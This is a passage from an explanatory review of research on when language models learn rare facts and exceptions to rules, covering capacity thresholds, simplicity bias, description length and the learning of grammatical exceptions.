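
Too little training could also explain the poor recall, so Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, keeping the biographies' share at 20%. Recall remained near zero even after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, where models saw only biographies, about 1,000 exposures to each one were enough to fill a model to capacity.

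As the facts' share of the training data fell from 80% to 40%, the number of steps the model needed to recall 40% of them rose in inverse proportion, as it would if only the number of exposures mattered. Below a 40% share, it rose far faster. At 25%, the model needed more than twice as many steps as predicted by even an exponential curve fitted to the larger shares. The experiments don't establish whether a model below the threshold would never learn the facts or would learn them after an extremely long time.

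Two further checks make it less likely that the transition is an artefact. It also appeared in the loss on the biographies, so it doesn't come from counting only exact answers. The general pattern also stayed the same when the batch size changed, which alters how many biographies the model sees per update but not per token. So what matters is the fact's share of the tokens.

The evidence from the largest models is weaker because they were still very early in training, while the theory describes models that have finished learning. The runs with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters showed a similar transition, but they trained on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, respectively.

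### Procedures have thresholds too

A model can only memorize biographies, but an exception detector has to work on new cases. Two other experiments by Gu and colleagues come closer to testing this. In the first, they took a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points, and mixed the result with ordinary web text. Again, the models failed below a critical model size or share of math data and succeeded above it. There are 99 million possible slope problems, and one model saw less than 5% of them in training but solved 60% of a random sample, so it must have learned a method.

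The second task was to find the largest of 30 numbers between 0 and 99. A 70-million-parameter model got 60% right after fewer than 3,500 different examples. It could not have memorized the answers, since there are 10⁶⁰ possible lists. Always answering "99" would be right about 26% of the time, because that is how often 99 appears in such lists. A score of 60% is clearly better, but guessing succeeds much more often on this task than on the biographies.

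### How fast the threshold falls

To measure the exponent, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups and made some groups much more frequent than others. Together, the biographies made up 1% of the text. For each model size, they went down the list from the most frequent group until recall dropped below 80%, and took that group's frequency as the threshold. The threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The loss on web text gave α ≈ 0.283, so the theory predicts an exponent of 1.283.

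A model ten times as large has a threshold about 14 times lower with the measured exponent (10^1.152 ≈ 14.2) and about 19 times lower with the predicted one. To learn facts a thousand times rarer, a model would have to be about 400 times as large, if the measured exponent held over that range.

The threshold may not fall with model size as fast as an exponent of 1.152 implies. In the earlier experiments, recall rose sharply at a share of between 25% and 30% for the 70-million-parameter model with 320,000 biographies, and between 30% and 40% for the 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million. Dividing each share by the number of biographies gives a rough threshold per biography, which is between 2.5 and 4 times lower in the larger model. Because that model is almost six times as large, the exponent implies a threshold nearly eight times lower. Insufficient training could explain the gap,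 since the larger model saw each biography at most about 100 times. Even so, the figure of 14 is best treated as a rough guide.

Gu and colleagues also tested real models with PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works, each with the monthly page views of the matching Wikipedia article. They used page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in a company's training data, which is hard to count. They then looked for the popularity above which a model answered at least 60% of the questions correctly. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families of open models, this threshold generally fell along a straight line as model size increased, with both on logarithmic scales, but the slope differed between families.

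A line fitted to 30 models relates a model's size to the facts it can reproduce. For OpenAI's GPT-4, it gives an estimate of 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. The trend is real, but it gives only a very rough estimate of any single model's size.

### Value per bit

The same reasoning puts facts and detectors on a single scale. Suppose a random fact takes h bits to store and comes up with frequency f. A model that has stored it saves h bits each time, so the gain is f × h. The cost is h bits of capacity. The value per bit is

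(f × h) / h = f

which is simply the fact's frequency. A passport number and a coin toss that come up equally often are worth the same per bit, although the passport number takes up more room. This is why the loss in the first theorem falls by exactly p for every bit.

The bits that a detector saves when it applies have no such connection to the bits it takes to build. Its value per bit is its gain divided by its cost, or about

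ε × D(b‖a) / cost

for a rare cue. No one has measured how many bits a language model needs to recognise an error code and change its prediction, so assume 2,000. The detector's value per bit is then 0.00065 / 2,000, or 0.000000325. It is worth as much per bit as a random fact that comes up in one log out of about 3 million, even though the error code itself appears in one out of 10,000.

We can compare it with two other things a model might learn from the logs. One is the serial number of a particular pump, which is 20 random bits and appears in one log per million. The other is a pattern like the synonym cue in the earlier comparison of scoring rules, which slightly improves a prediction in a tenth of all logs. We assume that the pattern also takes 2,000 bits of capacity.

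| What the model could learn | How often it applies | Bits saved each time | Cost (bits) | Value per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slight improvement on common logs | 1 log in 10 | 0.029 | 2,000 | 0.00000145 |
| One pump's serial number | 1 log in 1,000,000 | 20 | 20 | 0.00000100 |
| The error-code detector | 1 log in 10,000 | 6.5 | 2,000 | 0.00000033 |

The detector ranks last, so a model that fills its capacity in this order would learn a faint stylistic habit and a useless serial number before it learned to recognise a code that almost always means a fault. The detector would rank at least as high as the serial number only if it took up 650 bits or less. That could happen if the model already had most of what the detector needs, for instance because it had learned to recognise error codes in general from other parts of the text.

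A detector is worth learning only if its value per bit is at least that of a fact at the threshold frequency. If a model's threshold is one log in a million, the detector has about a third of the value per bit it needs, and the measured exponent implies that a model roughly 2.7 times as large would have room for it. But this assumes the training text is all logs. If logs were one document in 10,000, the detector would be worth as much per bit as a fact found in one document out of about 31 billion.

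### Where real models depart from the theory

Language models aren't optimal learners, so they can miss an exception that would have been worth the capacity needed to store it. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) prove a result for a simplified linear network that is much like the knapsack theorem, with squared error in place of log loss. The best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, which is a task's frequency multiplied by how much of that task the feature explains. In their experiments, however, small networks failed to learn rare tasks even when they could have represented a solution, partly because tasks competed during training.

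The amount of data sets a separate limit. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) analyses learners that need to see a pattern at least m times before they learn it. Raising m puts the rarest patterns out of reach at any given amount of data, but it doesn't change the exponent with which the loss falls as the data grows. So a model can fail to learn a fact because the fact makes up too small a share of the text for the model's capacity, or because it occurs too few times in total. More training on the same mixture helps only with the second problem.

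An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li seems to fit the second kind of failure better. They trained models on text in which seven out of eight tokens were "junk". With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, they stored only 1.3 times less than models trained without junk on 100 exposures per fact. Longer training therefore helped a great deal, whereas it made almost no difference for Gu and colleagues, even though biographies made up a larger share of their text. The two results are compatible if the junk contained little worth storing, as it would if its facts hardly ever recurred. Even rare facts would then have had little competition for capacity. If that is right, a fact's threshold depends heavily on the rest of the training text, so biographies that are easy to learn in one mixture could be impossible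 to learn in another.

Sharp thresholds are also hard to find outside the laboratory. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) asked models to list ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the works existed. Across 16 open models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the quality of the references rose along a smooth S-shaped curve as models got larger and topics more common. The share of references that were fully verified was 30% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 63% at 70 billion and 72% at 405 billion. Many of the wrong references were partly right, such as a real paper listed with the wrong year or journal.

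Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and similarly found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Li assumes that every model has a frequency cutoff below which it doesn't know facts, but within each tier the cutoff shows up as a gradual S-curve.

Smooth averages are consistent with the theory because real facts differ in frequency and difficulty, so each could have its own abrupt threshold while the total rises gradually. Gu and colleagues expect the transitions to be less visible in mixed data such as Wikipedia. But a smooth curve isn't evidence for abrupt thresholds, and the partly correct references suggest that a model can learn part of a single fact.

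The curve fitted by Smith and colleagues implies that a tenfold larger model makes up for a topic having about 1,600 times fewer publications, rather than 14 times fewer. The two figures measure different things, since the best-known paper on an obscure topic may still be fairly well known. The curve also leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks where facts appear in training text, likewise finds that frequency alone doesn't determine what a model learns and forgets. When a fact first appears in training and how the text refers to its subject may also matter.

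Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of training kept them from repeating every experiment with different random seeds. Their theory also assumes that the facts and the web text share no information. This assumption suits invented biographies well but exceptions less so, because an exception shares most of its context with the ordinary cases, and a detector for the exception may reuse features the model learned from those cases.

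The greedy method is also exactly right only for items that can be divided. Half of a list of serial numbers is worth half as much as the whole list, but half of a detector may be worth nothing. In a model that holds billions of bits, having to store a 2,000-bit detector whole hardly changes the best way to use the capacity. But a detector that is useless until complete could be a serious problem for gradient descent, which has to build it in small steps that each lower the loss.

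## Why a simple rule wins until exceptions have paid for a detector

A network can miss an exception even when it has plenty of spare capacity. Networks tend to learn simple predictors before, or instead of, more complex and more accurate ones, which is known as simplicity bias. According to a theory based on data compression, the more complex predictor replaces the simpler one when the bits it saves on the training examples exceed the extra bits needed to describe it. The theory therefore implies that the training data must contain a minimum number of exceptions before a network learns to detect them.

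### Early evidence of simplicity bias

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) found that a small network was biased towards simple functions before any training (*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*). The network reads seven yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no answer. These inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a list of 128 answers describes everything the network does, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible lists. The researchers drew the network's weights at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each list came up. If all lists were equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. But some came up very often, and all of the frequent ones were simple enough to compress well. The researchers estimated that the most and least likely lists differ in probability by 39 orders of magnitude.

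They linked this to a general bound on the probability P(f) that random weights produce a function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the function's estimated complexity in bits, and a and b are constants for the network. Each additional bit of complexity lowers the highest possible probability by a constant factor. To extend this to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that gradient descent finds solutions roughly in proportion to how often random weights would produce them. Their argument also compares functions that fit the training data equally well, whereas a base-rate rule fits worse than a detector.

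*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when a network can use either a simple feature or a complex one. In one experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. The digit is the simpler feature, but a network trained on only the photographs classified 95.4% of them correctly. Four standard image networks trained on the combined images all learned to use the digit alone. Shuffling the photographs among the images did not change their predictions.

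Another experiment by Shah and colleagues, closer to the problem of exceptions, used artificial data in which a simple feature gave the right class for 95% of examples and several complex features gave it for all of them. Without the simple feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they had enough capacity and data to learn the complex ones. When the simple feature was present, they ignored all the complex ones and classified about 95% of new examples correctly. They got at least 98% of the training examples right, so they had probably memorized many of those in which the simple feature fails.

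### Description length

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain such results with the minimum description length principle. Imagine sending someone the correct labels for N examples that they already have. You could first send them a predictor, then use it to encode the labels. A label to which the predictor gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is its log loss. The description length is the total number of bits:

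L(predictor) + Σ −log₂ p(label | example)

L is the number of bits it takes to describe the predictor, and the principle is to choose the predictor with the shortest total. The first part is a fixed cost, while the second grows with the number of examples. A more complex predictor therefore gives a shorter description once

N × gain > extra cost of describing it

where the gain is the reduction in average log loss compared with the simpler predictor. With few examples, the fixed cost decides which predictor is best. With many, accuracy does.

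This criterion accounts for both of Shah and colleagues' results. When the digit alone identifies the class, using the photograph too adds nothing, so no amount of data makes the photograph worth learning. In their artificial data, the simple feature left a tenth of the examples undecided, so the complex features could save at most 0.1 bits per example, compared with a full bit if the simple feature were absent. The criterion implies that a network might need ten times as many examples to learn a complex feature alongside a good simple one as to learn it alone.

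The ideal value of L is the length of the shortest program that computes the predictor, but no general procedure can find that length. Marty and colleagues instead estimate L from how quickly a network learns. They train a network on a few examples, measure its log loss on the next block, add that block to the training set and train again from scratch. Their estimate is the total amount by which the earlier losses exceed the final one. For example, if the excess loss per example fell in a straight line from 1 bit to zero over 1,000 examples, L would be about 500 bits. By this measure, a predictor is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

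### The coloured-digit experiments

Marty and colleagues tested the criterion on small images of handwritten digits, each coloured red or green. The task is to say whether the digit is 5 or higher. The images come from two "environments" with opposite colour codes, so red means "5 or higher" in one and "below 5" in the other. Some versions also have a watermark, a pattern of 32 pixels along the right edge. Each environment has its own set of watermarks, so a network that has memorized them can tell which colour code applies.

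In scenario A, three quarters of the images come from one environment and there are no watermarks. Colour alone gives the right answer 75% of the time, and shape always does. In scenario B, the environments are equally common, so colour alone is useless. A random 15% of the labels are flipped, which limits shape to 85% accuracy. But the colours match the flipped labels, so a network that has learned all 100 watermarks can combine them with colour to get every answer right. The gains in the table follow from these percentages.

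| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler predictor | Colour (75% right) | Shape (85% right) |
| More complex predictor | Shape (100% right) | Watermark and colour (100% right) |
| Largest possible gain per example | 0.81 bits | 0.61 bits |

The researchers trained networks on datasets of many sizes. To measure how much a network relied on a feature, they shuffled that feature among the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy. In scenario A, the networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on shape when they were plentiful. In scenario B, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate sizes, and the networks switched to the watermarks at larger ones. Both switches happened where the estimated description lengths crossed, but they were gradual, whereas the theory predicts a jump.

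Marty and colleagues then varied the reliability and complexity of the features. Making colour less reliable in scenario A made the switch happen earlier, because using shape then gave a larger gain per example. Adding more watermarks in scenario B delayed the switch. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

In scenario B, more data made the networks less robust because they memorized watermarks, which, unlike shape, would not be informative in a new environment. Similarly, a model given enough maintenance logs from one plant might learn that particular technicians' turns of phrase go with particular faults, which would improve its predictions for that plant but worsen them at the next one. So the criterion gives the point at which a complex pattern becomes worth learning, whether or not people would want a model to use it.

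Marty and colleagues estimated each feature's difficulty from how fast the same kind of network learns it in isolation, which makes the high correlation less surprising. The theory's main contribution is to predict what happens when the features compete. The test also used networks with only two hidden layers and features that are easy to separate, whereas the features in real text overlap and each may be only partly predictive. The optimizer, the procedure that turns losses into weight updates, matters too. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that networks trained with the optimizer Muon learn features more evenly than those trained with ordinary gradient descent, which helps on some data and hurts on other data.

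### When a detector pays for itself

Suppose again that a detector for the error code takes 2,000 bits to describe. It saves about 6.5 bits on each coded log, so it needs 2,000 / 6.5, or about 308, coded logs to save as many bits as its description takes. If one log in every 10,000 is coded, a collection must have about 3.1 million logs to include that many. A collection of a million logs contains only 100 coded ones, on which the detector would save 650 bits, so the base-rate rule gives the shorter description.

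The number of extra bits a detector needs depends on the model's earlier training. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex solutions easier to learn later, because the model has already learned some of the structure they need. If the detector needed only 650 more bits, 100 coded logs would be enough to justify it.

A rough approximation can delay the full detector. The crude detector described earlier, which also responds to harmless codes that are nine times as common, saves about 2.4 bits per coded log. If it takes 500 bits, it yields a net saving after about 210 coded logs. The full detector then takes another 1,500 bits but saves only 4.1 more bits per coded log, so it needs about 364 coded logs to make up the difference, instead of 308 without the crude detector. Marty and colleagues allow for such intermediate predictors in their calculations.

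These figures assume an ideal compressor. By the same arithmetic, a random fact would be worth storing as soon as it appeared twice, but Allen-Zhu and Li's models had stored only half as much after 100 exposures to each fact as after 1,000. So for a language model trained by gradient descent, 308 is better treated as a minimum than a forecast.

### Listing the exceptions instead

A model could also memorize the coded logs one by one. Picking out one log among a million takes about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9), so a list of fewer than about 100 distinct logs is shorter than a 2,000-bit detector. But a listed log saves 6.5 bits each time it appears, so listing it reduces the total only if the text contains at least four copies. The table shows how the best choice depends on the number of distinct coded logs and the number of copies, with net savings measured relative to the base-rate rule.

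| Distinct coded logs | Copies of each | Net saving from a list (bits) | Net saving from a detector (bits) | Shortest description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 2,700 | 1,900 | List |
| 150 | 4 | 900 | 1,900 | Detector |
| 200 | 1 | −2,700 | −700 | Base rate |
| 400 | 1 | −5,400 | 600 | Detector |

The first two rows each have 600 coded logs in total, but only the more varied set favours a detector. Repeating the same few exceptions many times encourages the model to memorise a list of them, which doesn't help with a new log.

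Earlier work on neural networks led to similar ideas. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) proposes that training favours solutions that memorize as few examples as possible. In its simulations, networks used a misleading feature and memorized the exceptions only when the exceptions were a small minority. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) studies networks that first memorize their training data and much later learn a general method. Memorizing becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while the general method's efficiency stays the same, so the two are about equally efficient at some critical dataset size.

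However, a network may never reach that point if it can easily memorize the exceptions. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a simple model on data with a reliable feature and a misleading one that was easier to learn and matched the label in 90% of cases. The model learned the misleading feature first, then the reliable one, which let it get the other 10% right. When each example also had its own random noise, the model used the noise to memorize the 10%, and training no longer pushed it to learn the reliable feature.

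Bayat and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this failure persists even as the number of examples grows without limit. In that limit the penalty on large weights vanishes, so a longer list adds almost no penalty. The description-length criterion penalizes every stored bit, which is more realistic for a language model because it can store only a small fraction of a bit per token of its training text.

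### The number of exceptions or their share

The description-length account conflicts with the capacity account of the previous section. Both compare the detector's gain with its cost, but they set different minimum values per bit:

- description length: gain / cost > 1/N
- limited capacity: gain / cost > the value of one more bit spent on the rest of the text

Under the first condition, enough data will justify any detector that brings a gain. A hundred million logs would include 10,000 coded ones, on which the 2,000-bit detector would save 65,000 bits. Under the second condition, the number of logs does not matter, so a model too small for the detector will not learn it from more logs of the same kind.

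In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters learned a response to a rare trigger from about 250 documents, and that this number stayed nearly constant as the training data grew.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, also found what look like minimum counts. They studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital, and tested whether a single linear formula could approximate how a model gets from one to the other. Such a formula reliably worked once the paired names had appeared together often enough on average:

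| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

For the OLMo models, it did not matter when in training a relation reached the required count. Merullo and colleagues examined versions of the 7-billion-parameter model that had read from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, so the same count could be a share of the training data almost fifty times larger for one version than for another. But they observed existing models and did not vary the frequencies. Models can also recall facts without such a formula. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although each star had appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average.

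On the other side, Gu and colleagues found that a small model recalled almost none of its biographies after about 3,000 exposures to each, because their share of the text was too low. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of share more directly with larger models. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into ordinary web text, choosing at random how many copies of each to include, up to 256. On nearly every task, a model with 8 billion parameters memorized less from the same number of copies when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion, as expected if share matters.

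Wei and colleagues also found that, when trained on 500 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model needed fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter model. So a model needs more examples as its training text grows, but fewer as its parameter count grows. If developers increase both, the effects could roughly cancel.

### How the two accounts could agree

The capacity account makes it possible to estimate how nearly they would cancel. For a model of capacity M, the threshold frequency is proportional to M^(−(1+α)), where α describes how fast the loss on web text falls as models grow. Suppose that the amount of training text grows in proportion to M, as in a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. The number of examples needed is the threshold frequency times the amount of text:

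M^(−(1+α)) × M = M^(−α)

The required share falls steeply even though the required number falls only slowly. Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.152 and predicted 1.283, which correspond to α = 0.152 and α = 0.283.

| Model size and amount of text | Share needed (measured exponent) | Number needed (measured exponent) | Number needed (predicted exponent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 1 | 1 |
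| 10× | 1/14 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 100× | 1/201 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

As a model grows from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the required number would fall to 63% of its original value with the measured exponent, or to 42% with the predicted one. Someone looking only for large changes could reasonably call that "near-constant", even though a model's capacity and an example's share determined it. This agreement is inferred from two separate studies, neither of which tested the combined prediction. Gu and colleagues measured the threshold on invented biographies, while Souly and colleagues studied a different kind of learning.

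An earlier theory lends the inference some support. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats what a network learns as separate skills that each take the same number of parameters. It assumes that the k-th most common skill occurs with frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)). The number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, N, so the rarest skill it learns has a frequency proportional to N^(−(1+α)). Gu and colleagues derived the same relationship from the knapsack problem.

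Michaud and colleagues also assume that a network must see at least τ examples of a skill to learn it, however much capacity it has. If models and datasets grow together, the number of examples required by capacity slowly falls below τ, and the required number then stays at τ. A constant count could therefore mean that capacity no longer limits what the network learns, in which case the count would be poor evidence about smaller models.

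Their experiments with 500 artificial subtasks fit the idea of separate skills. Each subtask required a rough minimum network size and a rough minimum amount of data to learn. In real language models, though, predictions of most tokens improved gradually over several model sizes, so a token's loss may depend on many skills.

The near-cancellation would fail if the threshold fell more slowly than model size grows. The rough comparison of Gu and colleagues' 70-million- and 410-million-parameter models implies an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.8. Making both the model and the dataset ten times larger would then multiply the number of examples needed by about 1.6 to 3. This estimate is weak, but even a modest error in the exponent could mean that the number of examples needed rises instead of slowly falling.

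The type of exception also matters. If larger models have more features that a detector can reuse, they need fewer bits to encode the detector, and the threshold for learning it might fall faster with model size than the threshold for learning a biography.

The calculation also assumes that the amount of text grows only in proportion to model size, but developers often train on far more. Meta's Llama 3 models trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to Wei and colleagues, or almost 1,900 tokens per parameter for the version with 8 billion parameters. If capacity is the limiting factor and the model stays the same size, an exception has to appear ten times as often to keep the same share when there is ten times as much text.

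## Experiments in which rules and their exceptions compete

Invented biographies follow no rule, so a model that memorizes them isn't learning exceptions. To study how a rule competes with its exceptions, researchers have to put both in the same training text and control how often each occurs. A 2020 experiment did this with artificial facts. More recent studies address similar questions about grammar, which has many productive rules with well-known exceptions.

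### Facts that fit a pattern and facts that don't

In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) studied BERT, an early Google language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained it from scratch on short facts about made-up entities, equivalent to "sparrows can fly", and tested whether it could fill in the last part of each fact. For the memory tests, they reduced BERT to one layer so that it couldn't store all the facts.

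The first test used 800,000 random facts, each of which appeared between 1 and 100 times in the training text. The model recalled about 80% of the facts that appeared 100 times and almost none of those that appeared fewer than 15 times.

In the second test, many of the facts followed a pattern. Entities came in groups of 250, like species of bird, and the attributes of each group's members came from a shared pool of ten. Some members also had an exception, an attribute picked at random from all 2,250. When every fact appeared once in the text, the model recalled all of the pattern-following facts and about 80% of the exceptions. When each exception appeared ten times, it recalled all of the exceptions but only about 90% of the pattern-following facts.

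Facts that follow the pattern take less memory to store. Each member had each attribute in the pool with a probability of one half, so a model that knows the pool needs only about 1 bit to record whether a member has an attribute, compared with about 11 bits (log₂ 2,250) for an exception. Kassner and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of fact compete for limited memory. However, the extra copies also took up a larger share of the training updates, and the experiment had no larger model for comparison, so it can't separate this effect from that of limited memory.

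A single copy was enough for most exceptions in the second test, while 14 copies weren't enough in the first. The random facts in the first test had 125,000 possible answers instead of 2,250, and they had no pattern that could save capacity. So 15 copies isn't a general threshold, because the number a fact needs depends on the kind of fact and on the rest of the text.

Another experiment tested whether a model could learn when a rule doesn't apply. It used a larger model, close to BERT's usual size, and relations that hold in both directions, like "is married to". The model correctly reversed 98.4% of the facts it hadn't seen reversed in training, but it also reversed nearly all the facts about random relations.

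The training text had not indicated that any relation was one-way, so Kassner and colleagues added some one-way relations, such as "is the parent of". The same entity could come first in one of these facts and last in another, but no fact appeared in reverse. The model memorized the facts perfectly, yet in new cases it still treated about 85% of the one-way relations as symmetric. It scored almost perfectly on symmetric relations, so a test on those alone would have missed the error.

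Kassner and colleagues warn that the result may not hold with millions of examples of each relation. They also looked at models trained on ordinary text, but couldn't tell whether those models had learned a rule or memorized the facts. For example, a model may correctly complete both "Jakarta is the capital of" and "The capital of Indonesia is" only because both sentences are common on the web.

### How many exceptions a rule can survive

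Linguists have approached the same competition from the other side, by asking how many exceptions it takes for a learner to give up a rule. The linguist Charles Yang proposed an exact answer in 2016, the Tolerance Principle. A rule that could apply to N items survives if the number of exceptions, e, satisfies

e ≤ N / ln N

With 100 items, the rule can have at most 21 exceptions. With 1,000 it can have 144, so the tolerated share falls from 21% to 14%. Yang explains the limit by processing time. If a speaker has to check every known exception before applying the rule, a long list slows down all the regular cases, and beyond some point memorizing each item separately is faster. The description-length criterion also penalizes listing exceptions, but it measures the penalty in bits instead of time.

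In English, the rule of adding "-s" to form a plural holds despite exceptions such as "children" and "sheep", because it works for most nouns. German has five plural endings. According to *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021), none of them covers enough nouns to be the general rule, with the rest as exceptions, so a learner has to divide the nouns by gender and sound and look for a rule within each group.

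The principle makes two predictions that set it apart from most accounts of learning. A learner should adopt a rule either fully or not at all, and only the number of different items should matter, not how often each is repeated. Some evidence from infants fits the principle, which predicts a limit of 5.77 exceptions for 16 sentences. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026) cites an experiment in which 14-month-olds learned a word-order rule from 11 sentences that followed it and 5 that didn't, but not from 10 and 6.

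Friedman and colleagues then tested BabyBERTa, a small BERT-like model designed to learn from about as much language as a child hears. Each training sentence consisted of three nonsense words followed by the same three words in a different order. The rule was to swap the first two (ABC–BAC), while the exceptions swapped the last two (ABC–ACB). They tested the model on new words, checking whether its log loss was lower for the rule's order than for an order that never appeared in training.

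Neither prediction held. The model's accuracy fell gradually as the share of exceptions grew, with no significant drop at the threshold, and it was often high where the principle predicts complete failure. Accuracy also depended heavily on repetition. After four passes through 4,000 sentences, the model had learned nothing, even without exceptions, but after ten passes it had learned a substantial amount. Its accuracy was then similar to that of a model trained for four passes on 10,000 sentences, which is also 40,000 sentences in total.

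A second experiment used strings of sixteen binary digits. The rule was that a string should begin with 1, and the exceptions began with 0. Learning took hundreds of examples instead of thousands, but again there was no jump at the threshold.

We wouldn't expect log loss to produce one here. The other fifteen digits were random, so nothing in a string could indicate whether it was an exception. The best prediction for the first digit is the base rate, and a model that has learned it will prefer 1 as long as exceptions make up less than half of the strings. This experiment therefore tests how well a model learns a majority pattern from noisy data, and has little bearing on whether it could learn to detect exceptions that have a cue.

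### Learning what not to say

Some exceptions to grammatical rules are harder to learn because text contains no direct evidence of them. English speakers accept "The meeting lasted one hour" but not "One hour was lasted by the meeting". A learner could notice that "was lasted by" never occurs, but a rare verb like "defenestrate" may never occur in the passive either, and speakers still accept "The editor was defenestrated".

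Linguists have two main explanations for how people learn such restrictions:

- **Preemption** means learning from a competing form. Someone who keeps hearing "She made me laugh", where "She laughed me" would have expressed the same thing, concludes that the second form is wrong.
- **Entrenchment** means learning from all of a word's other uses. Every "He laughed" and "They laughed at it" also counts against "She laughed me".

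Log loss could in principle support learning from absence. The probabilities of all the words that could follow "She laughed" must add up to 1, so whenever a different word follows, training tends to lower the probability of "me". But this doesn't show which absences a model learns from, or whether what it learns about other verbs outweighs what it learns from those absences.

*Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (Leong and Linzen, 2024) tested entrenchment by changing how often verbs appeared in the passive. Leong and Linzen trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on 100 million words of web text and measured each verb's "passive drop", which is how much lower a passive sentence scores than the matching active one. With unaltered training text, the models' passive drops for 28 verbs correlated at about 0.9 with those from human ratings.

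The researchers then removed passive sentences until an ordinary verb was as rare in the passive as an exceptional one. For example, "drop" originally appeared in 3,279 active sentences and 1,146 passive ones. To match "last", they kept 3,253 active sentences and 18 passive ones. Across twelve verb pairs, the ordinary verb's passive drop rose by 2 to 4 points, but in most cases it stayed well below the exceptional verb's. So frequency matters, but the models must also have used other information to learn the exceptions.

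Removing passives takes away direct evidence that they are acceptable, so a model could score them lower without learning from their absence. Leong and Linzen avoid this problem in another experiment by adding a new verb that appeared up to 2,000 times in active sentences and never in the passive. The gap between active and passive scores grew with the number of active sentences, as entrenchment predicts. But sentences with the new verb also scored higher overall as the verb became more familiar, so the gap could have widened because active sentences became more likely, without the model treating the passive as wrong.

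### Two studies of preemption that disagree

Guo, Wu and Yiu conclude in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) that language models learn by preemption. They tested 14 existing models on 120 combinations of verbs and constructions, such as "donated the books to the library" and the unacceptable "donated the library the books". They measured the difference in log loss per word between the unconventional sentence and the conventional one.

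To separate preemption from entrenchment, one experiment compared 20 verbs that have one dominant competing form with 20 equally frequent verbs that don't. For LLaMA-2 7B, the average difference was 2.36 bits per word for the first group and 0.91 for the second. If only a verb's overall frequency mattered, the two averages should have been similar.

Guo and colleagues also trained the smallest GPT-2 model further. Tripling the frequency of the conventional form for ten verbs widened the gap by 0.73 bits, while tripling that of the unconventional form narrowed it by only 0.29. They interpret the asymmetry as a sign of preemption, but acknowledge that the model's original training already favoured the conventional forms, which could produce the same result.

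In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained models with 115 million parameters from scratch on 26 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers. For each of six verbs, such as "laugh" and "sneeze", they removed every sentence of the type "She made me laugh" from one version of the text, and the same number of other sentences with that verb from another. If preemption occurs, removing the competing form should make "She laughed me" more likely.

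Instead, it generally became less likely. The models seem to have treated "She made me laugh" as evidence for "She laughed me". Many other verbs allow both forms, as in "She made the water boil" and "She boiled the water", so a model can learn that verbs that appear in one form tend to appear in the other. After a model read a sentence with the competing form during training, its log loss on the two forms also tended to rise and fall together.

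When Wang and colleagues removed the roughly 7,500 sentences that used the competing form, covering all verbs at once, they found a weak preemption effect. The results for single verbs are less secure because some of the changes were tiny. "Smile", for example, appeared in the competing form only 15 times. For "smile" and "sneeze", the effect reversed direction when the researchers repeated the experiment with the text split into tokens differently.

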